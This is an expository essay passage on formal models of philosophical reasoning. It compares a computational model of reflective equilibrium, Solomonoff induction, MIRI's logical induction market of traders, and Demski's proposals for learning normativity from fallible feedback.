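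Dai found this hard to understand, and asked which philosophical questions it would clarify and who had succeeded this way before. The commenter replied that the opposite question was more natural, since people learn best where feedback is fast and plentiful. Just as physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence, the commenter argued, someone who wants to understand people should create institutions and persuade others. In the commenter's own experience, acting and often failing had clarified everything from practical decisions to personal values.

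History provides a better answer to Dai's second question. Probability theory grew partly out of disputes over gambling, and people who got the odds wrong lost money. Facts can also influence moral principles. Brun and colleagues mention Manuel Cordes's example of the British rule against trying someone twice for the same crime. Once DNA testing could reveal that a court had acquitted a guilty person, the rule clashed with people's judgments about such cases, and Britain gave it up.

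A mixture that learned from success would predict how well people do after adopting a philosophical view, and someone would score its predictions against the results. This works fairly well for methods of reaching a goal that everyone accepts, but it fails when the question is which goal to have. A company whose owners think that animal suffering doesn't matter may make more money than its competitors, but that isn't evidence that the owners are right. The commenter, who does not take moral realism very seriously, would call philosophy "good" only if it helps with problems people care about. That definition leaves out the question of what people should care about.

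Seeing who makes more money doesn't always settle a dispute about how to make it, because the two sides can expect the same payments and disagree about what they show. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you also to take an open box containing $1,000. People who take one box usually leave much richer. One participant in the 2026 thread was puzzled that someone could admit this and still argue for taking both. Another explained that some people who take both boxes don't regard a perfectly predictable choice as free, and so consider the comparison irrelevant.

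### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

According to *Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism*, anyone can check a forecast against the outcome, but for questions about what people ought to do, "it's intuitions all the way down". The paper therefore suggests judging the process of reasoning instead of its results. The best-known candidate for such a process is reflective equilibrium, which Nelson Goodman proposed and the political philosopher John Rawls named. People start with their judgments about a topic, look for a theory that systematizes them, and revise judgments and theory in turn until the two fit.

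Critics have long complained that this is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered with a model that a computer can run. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, which may contradict one another in ways they haven't noticed. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles. An "achievement function" gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

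Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

| Measure | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Account | Commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and, at 0.3 of the penalty, consequences of the theory that the person hasn't accepted |
| Systematicity | Additional principles, relative to the number of sentences that follow from the theory |
| Faithfulness | Starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed |

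Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is the relevant shortfall as a fraction. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory. Because x is squared, a small shortfall lowers the measure only slightly.

In the main example there are seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. Someone starts with commitments to 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are inconsistent because 2 rules out 4. With sentence 1 as the theory and the commitments unchanged, the score is 0.982. If the person gives up sentence 2 and accepts everything that sentence 1 implies, the commitments become consistent. The score loses 0.002 for faithfulness and gains 0.018 for account, which brings it to 0.998, the highest possible from this starting point.

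The simulated person chooses the best theory for their current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops, since the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, it reached a combination with the highest possible score 95% of the time. In three quarters of those runs, the commitments matched the theory's consequences exactly. When the researchers instead varied the weights at random, the two figures were 88% and 65%.

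The model has a definition of success and a signal that the process has finished, both of which philosophical debate seems to lack. But it defines success as coherence. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium amounts to "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices", and Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative it is depends on the weights. With their own weights, the more serious worry is that it is not conservative enough. Anyone who adopts a single principle and accepts exactly what follows from it scores at least 0.90, whatever they believed before. Someone who starts with sentences 3, 4 and 5 can reach a perfect score of 1 by adopting sentence 1 and its consequences. If they instead keep only sentence 3 and adopt it as their theory, they still score 0.992.

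### Fit and system

The universal prior also weighs fit against simplicity, but it measures both in bits. A longer theory is better if it reduces the loss by more bits than it adds to the description. The size of that reduction depends on how reliable the verdicts are.

The 2021 model counts every principle equally, however long or complicated, and does not estimate how reliable commitments are. If a theory with one principle settles every sentence in the topic, adding a second is worthwhile if it removes at least two conflicts. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping very complicated principles off the list of sentences, but someone then has to decide which ones are too complicated. They also leave open whether the model's weights are part of the method, depend on the topic, or are up to each person. The universal prior needs no such weights, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of reference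 machine, which determines how many bits each principle takes.

The greater difference is in what happens to evidence that doesn't fit. In one of the simulations, the first theory contains sentences 2 and 3, but sentence 3 explains only itself. The simulated person drops it as a principle to make the theory simpler, then drops it as a commitment so that the theory fits perfectly again. After that, the discarded judgment counts only through faithfulness, which has a weight of one tenth. Solomonoff's predictor can treat an observation as noise, but it can't remove it from the data, so the loss stays in the total.

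Ben Martin's account of logic, which Brun and colleagues contrast with reflective equilibrium, lies between the two. Martin compares rival theories by how well they explain and predict people's judgments about which inferences are acceptable. Some of these judgments, such as those about certain steps in mathematical proofs, are not open to revision. It can also be rational to keep both a theory and a judgment that conflicts with it. Martin's account therefore preserves conflicting evidence, as Solomonoff's theory does, but it needs some judgments secure enough to test theories against. Logicians can take these from mathematics, but it is hard to see where ethicists would find them.

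Later work has mostly examined how the 2021 model behaves. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of it over a wide range of settings. The results depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, so they drew no general conclusion about the model's performance. In a separate study that Brun and colleagues summarize, Freivogel asked whether the method leads people to agree. A single simulated person fairly often reached the same result each time, even though the process breaks ties at random. Simulated people with different starting views seldom reached the same result, although their views did move closer together and became compatible more often.

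Two Solomonoff predictors with different reference machines almost surely converge if a computable source supplies the data, because they learn from the same observations. People seeking reflective equilibrium have no shared observations to bring them together. Using a different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that it is surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. In their simulations for the 2025 collection, agreement became more likely when people communicated more. But these simulated people treat one another's verdicts as precedents, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among people who judged independently.

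## Logical induction as an extension of the template to mathematics

Mathematicians also have to judge claims that no observation will settle. For example, a probability of about 10% seems reasonable for the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, until someone works it out. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory behind safe AI, built a formal theory of such judgments. They call it a "Solomonoff-style approach". A recent survey, *Math for AI safety* (2026), presents the theory as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

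Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. One of its rules is that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In the logician's sense, anything implies a true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Earlier writers proposed relaxing the rule until someone proves the implication, but that doesn't settle which probabilities to use in the meantime.

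Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They built two of these into their theory: a program can compute the probabilities, and nobody can reliably make money by betting against them. They then derived ten more. No theory can have all 17. One of them requires becoming certain of a generalization after seeing every instance of it, but no computable method can do this and also be logically consistent in the long run.

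### Prices, proofs and traders

The theory treats probabilities as prices. Every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a price between $0 and $1 each day. A share in the sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly releases theorems. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem that can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.

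The traders are programs. On day n, each trader produces a rule that determines how many shares of which sentences it buys or sells at that day's prices. It must do this efficiently, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader's shares are valued in every plausible world, since the proofs that would settle their value may not have arrived yet. A plausible world assigns true or false to each sentence, consistent with the theorems released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed level but can rise without limit. A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that satisfies this criterion.

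Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5. After that, it gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

If traders were paid only when a proof appeared, prices would measure whether a sentence is provable rather than whether it is true, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out. Valuing shares in plausible worlds lets unprovable sentences have sensible prices. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once a proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even though nobody will ever prove either sentence.

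### Pricing distant digits of π

One example is a sequence of claims that certain digits of π are 7s. The nth claim is about a digit so far out that no efficient program can compute it by day n, though the theorem prover will eventually prove or disprove the claim.

Suppose the price of each new claim is 6 cents. A trader can buy a share, wait for the proof or disproof, and buy a share in a newer claim. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, 1,000 shares cost $60 and pay about $100. The trader never has more than one unsettled share, so its risk is limited, but its profit keeps growing. If the price were 15 cents, a trader could sell 1,000 shares for $150 and pay out about $100. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. This assumes the digits are hard to predict. If 7s were more common at places an efficient program could pick out, traders could profit from that pattern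 until the prices reflected it.

Some traders can make money without knowing anything about π. Suppose there are ten claims about one of its digits, one for each value from 0 to 9, and their prices add up to 93 cents. A trader who buys one share of each is guaranteed a payment of $1, for a profit of 7 cents. So the ten prices must eventually add up to about $1, however hard the digit is to compute.

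### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one trading firm. It gives each trader various budgets and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget. With a budget of b dollars, the kth trader on the list has a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the firm. On each day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the whole firm can make at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, so the firm's total profit always stays below $1.

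If some trader could exploit these prices, so could the firm. For example, trader 5 with a budget of $3 has a weight of 1/256. The rest of the firm can lose at most $2, so the firm earns at least 1/256 of this trader's profit, less $2. Since the firm earns less than $1, the trader can never earn more than $768, counting from the day it joins. The argument closely resembles the proof of Solomonoff's regret bound, with the trader's weight in place of the hypothesis's weight.

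Suitable prices exist only because the traders' orders have to change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents, since it would then be true, and sell it at any other price, since it would then be false. It would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change gradually must have some price at which it neither buys nor sells. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of a series of such sentences approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can determine which side of 50 cents they are on.

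These sentences are almost the same as the sequence in Putnam's argument, in which each bit is the opposite of the one to which the predictor gives the higher probability. A program that ran the whole pricing algorithm could work out which sentences are true and beat the market on every one. The criterion allows this because the algorithm is much slower than any of the traders it has to withstand. So a universal method can be computable if its rivals have to be faster than it is.

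### What the theorems guarantee

Every sentence's price converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make 20 cents on every swing by buying low and selling high. In the limit, theorems are priced at $1, disprovable sentences are priced at zero, and the prices together obey the laws of probability.

Any theory that waited for proofs could achieve that much. A more surprising theorem shows that a logical inductor can price sentences accurately long before they are proved. Take a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs for an extremely long time. Suppose nobody can prove this about its outputs in general, though running the program on any particular input n proves it for that input. The sentence that the output for n is 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down, and for all large enough n its price is close to $1 by day n, even if the proof will take a trillion days.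 Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

That trust comes from a track record. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies estimates based on explicit but informal arguments, and contrasts these with a logical inductor's reliance on methods that have done well so far. A price of 99 cents can therefore be reliable without explaining why the sentence is true.

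Prices also become accurate for sentences about the prices themselves. If the price of some sentence is between 60 and 70 cents on day n, the sentence stating this fact will have a price near $1 on that day, once n is large enough. Roughly speaking, later prices also count as more reliable than current ones. Conditional on a sentence's future price exceeding 95 cents, its current probability is at least about 95%, except for paradoxical sentences. Solomonoff's mixture has nothing comparable, since its hypotheses can't describe the mixture itself.

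Another theorem connects the two theories. If we add symbols to the language that the axioms don't mention, and read them as the bits of an unknown sequence, the limiting prices of sentences about these symbols give a probability for every string of bits. This probability is always at least a fixed positive fraction of the one that Solomonoff's mixture gives, so the limiting prices dominate the mixture. The converse fails, and one reason is that the limiting prices give a positive probability to the set of all consistent completions of the axioms of arithmetic, while the mixture gives it none.

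Logical induction helps with Dai's story about the aliens' box. In a language with a symbol for the box's answers, "the box is right about every program" is a single sentence that the axioms of arithmetic can't refute. A logical inductor provably assigns any such sentence a limiting probability above zero, so it can come to believe the aliens. But Tarski's theorem still applies to the language, so Dai's regress remains.

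### Comparison with Solomonoff induction

| Part | Solomonoff induction | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What has a probability | Strings of bits | Sentences of a formal language |
| Evidence | The next bit | Newly proved theorems |
| Members of the pool | All computable hypotheses | All efficient traders |
| Guarantee | Limited regret against each hypothesis | No trader with limited losses gains without limit |
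| Computability | Only limit-computable | Computable, but impractically slow |
| Arbitrary choice | Reference machine | Order of the traders, and how fast they must be |

The biggest change is in the pool, where traders replace hypotheses. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict all the data, whereas a trader only needs to find one fault in the prices. For example, a trader might only compare the price of each sentence with that of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the other. Philosophical criticism often works this way. A critic can show that two of a philosopher's claims conflict without knowing which is false or having a theory of their own.

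Solomonoff's bound on regret holds from the first bit, but the logical induction criterion is weaker and guarantees nothing about prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. No program can compute, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, or above any other level short of $1. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible. So although the algorithm is computable, its users would not know when to trust a price.

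### Does the criterion capture philosophical competence?

In *My take on agent foundations*, zhukeepa argues that the main achievement is the criterion, not the algorithm. On this view, the algorithm only shows that the criterion can be satisfied, and a safe and highly capable AI would satisfy it while working quite differently from the algorithm. According to zhukeepa, the criterion exactly defines what it means never to get permanently stuck in an error, or "epistemic pit". A trader can profit from a reasoner's error for ever if and only if the reasoner is stuck in it for ever.

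This idea is attractive because earlier proposals were loose lists of properties that might not be compatible. But the criterion covers only errors that an efficient trader can find and eventually profit from, either in every plausible world or in some of them with little risk in the others. It also allows a reasoner to be wrong for a billion years, as long as it recovers.

The criterion constrains prices least on questions that the axioms leave open, such as whether arithmetic is consistent. A logical inductor based on the usual axioms will eventually put a high price on the claim that no proof of up to a million characters reaches a contradiction, and likewise for any other length that a program can specify. But the axioms can't prove that there is no contradiction at all, so the price of that statement must settle strictly between $0 and $1, and the criterion doesn't determine where. If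 philosophical questions are like this, a reasoner can satisfy the criterion and hold almost any view on them with moderate confidence.

Dai replied that zhukeepa was using "metaphilosophical competence" in a different sense. Dai uses the term for the ability to reason about philosophical reasoning, for example to work out how to teach it to an AI. In Dai's view, research like MIRI's improves general rationality, but even solving every problem on its agenda would not enable MIRI to create a philosophically competent AI. The researchers were doing philosophy when they worked on logical uncertainty, but their result was not a theory of philosophical reasoning.

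zhukeepa agreed that the term was confusing, but suspected that enough rationality, philosophical competence or metaphilosophical competence would bring the other two with it. Dai found this plausible but was not convinced. Someone might discover an algorithm for philosophy and be unable to run it efficiently. A robot might also have a philosophy module that is connected only to a speaker, so that it explains what rational action is and never acts on it.

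The history of logical induction supports Dai. zhukeepa cites it as an example of philosophical progress, with the desired properties as the data and the criterion as the hypothesis that fitted most of them. People had to collect the properties, notice that some conflicted, decide which to give up, and think of limiting the traders' speed. A logical inductor does none of this. It prices sentences in a language someone has already chosen. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it has no way to decide what to think about and that it finds new patterns only by trying every efficient program.

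A theory can be useful without being a theory of philosophy. Another commenter wrote that such work is meant to help developers understand what good reasoning is, and relayed a comparison with people trying to build a space rocket before anyone has developed calculus or orbital mechanics. Even by that standard, logical induction covers only part of what a philosopher does.

### What could replace the theorem prover

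Garrabrant and colleagues point out that logical induction formally needs only basic statements that can be true or false, a language for combining them, and some process that asserts statements over time. The process doesn't have to be a theorem prover, and the statements could be about the pixels of a webcam. In philosophy, the process might be a panel of experts who announce a conclusion whenever they agree.

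The theory never allows the process to retract anything. Suppose the panel had announced in 1950 that knowledge is justified true belief. The price of that sentence would have gone to $1, and no later argument could have lowered it permanently. If the panel had then announced the opposite after reading Gettier, the result would have been worse. No world can make both announcements true, so from then on there would be no plausible worlds in which to value anyone's shares. No trader could count as exploiting the market, so any prices would satisfy the criterion.

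A safer process asserts only what follows by logic, which philosophers rarely dispute. For example, "insects feel pain" and "it is wrong to farm anything that feels pain" together imply "it is wrong to farm insects." If shares in the first two sentences cost 70 and 80 cents, a share in the third must cost at least 50 cents. If it cost only 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each of the first two and buy one of the third, taking in $1.20. In every plausible world the trader would owe at most $1 overall, and so would make at least 20 cents.

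Logic alone would therefore make the prices consistent with every valid argument, including arguments nobody has thought of yet. But it would not settle whether insects feel pain, because both answers are logically consistent. For sentences that logic leaves undecided, the theory guarantees only a minimum price, which is higher for sentences with shorter descriptions. The choice of language would strongly influence the answers, as it does with the universal prior. Somebody would also have to translate the arguments into a formal language, and philosophers often disagree about how to do that.

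### Learning from feedback that nobody fully trusts

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) is the most direct attempt to do without a trusted process. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what one "should" do, and asks how a system could learn it if any piece of feedback might be wrong. Children, for example, learn to speak correctly from people who make mistakes, and no dictionary or teacher is the final authority on correct language.

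Jérémy, who reviewed the post, notes that this goal differs from both imitating people and learning their values. A system that imitates people perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Demski doubts that norms maximize any set of values, because they result from complex negotiation between people.

A system that handles unreliable feedback by assuming a fixed error rate, such as 10%, cannot correct that rate if it is wrong. It could learn the rate instead, but its method for learning might also be wrong, and so might any method for correcting that one. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up post, starts from the related problem that nobody has a perfect loss function (the score that training tries to minimize). Demski proposes accepting feedback at every level, so that people can correct an answer, how the system interprets corrections, or how it learns to interpret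 them.

This suits philosophy better than a theorem prover does. A philosopher who dismisses an intuition about a strange case is correcting how people should treat evidence, not adding another piece of evidence of the same kind. In its first form, however, the agenda was mostly a list of requirements with a tentative formal model. The study of logical uncertainty was in a similar position before 2016, when researchers had many properties they wanted but no criterion that provably implied most of them.

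Demski has continued the work in *Pointing at Normativity*, a series of posts that includes a revised formal model, *Complete Feedback* (2024) and *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence* (2025). *Complete Feedback* returns to logical induction and proposes that the people training a system should be able to add any trader to its market. A critic could then add a trader that bets against verdicts about far-fetched cases, instead of declaring those verdicts false. Other traders could bet against the critic's trader, so no one's judgment would be final.

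This solves the problem of retractions, because a trader that loses its money also loses its influence. In mathematics, traders lose money because proofs eventually settle most of their bets. But a trader that bets that insects feel pain, and keeps its other bets consistent with that one, may never lose anything, even if insects don't feel pain.
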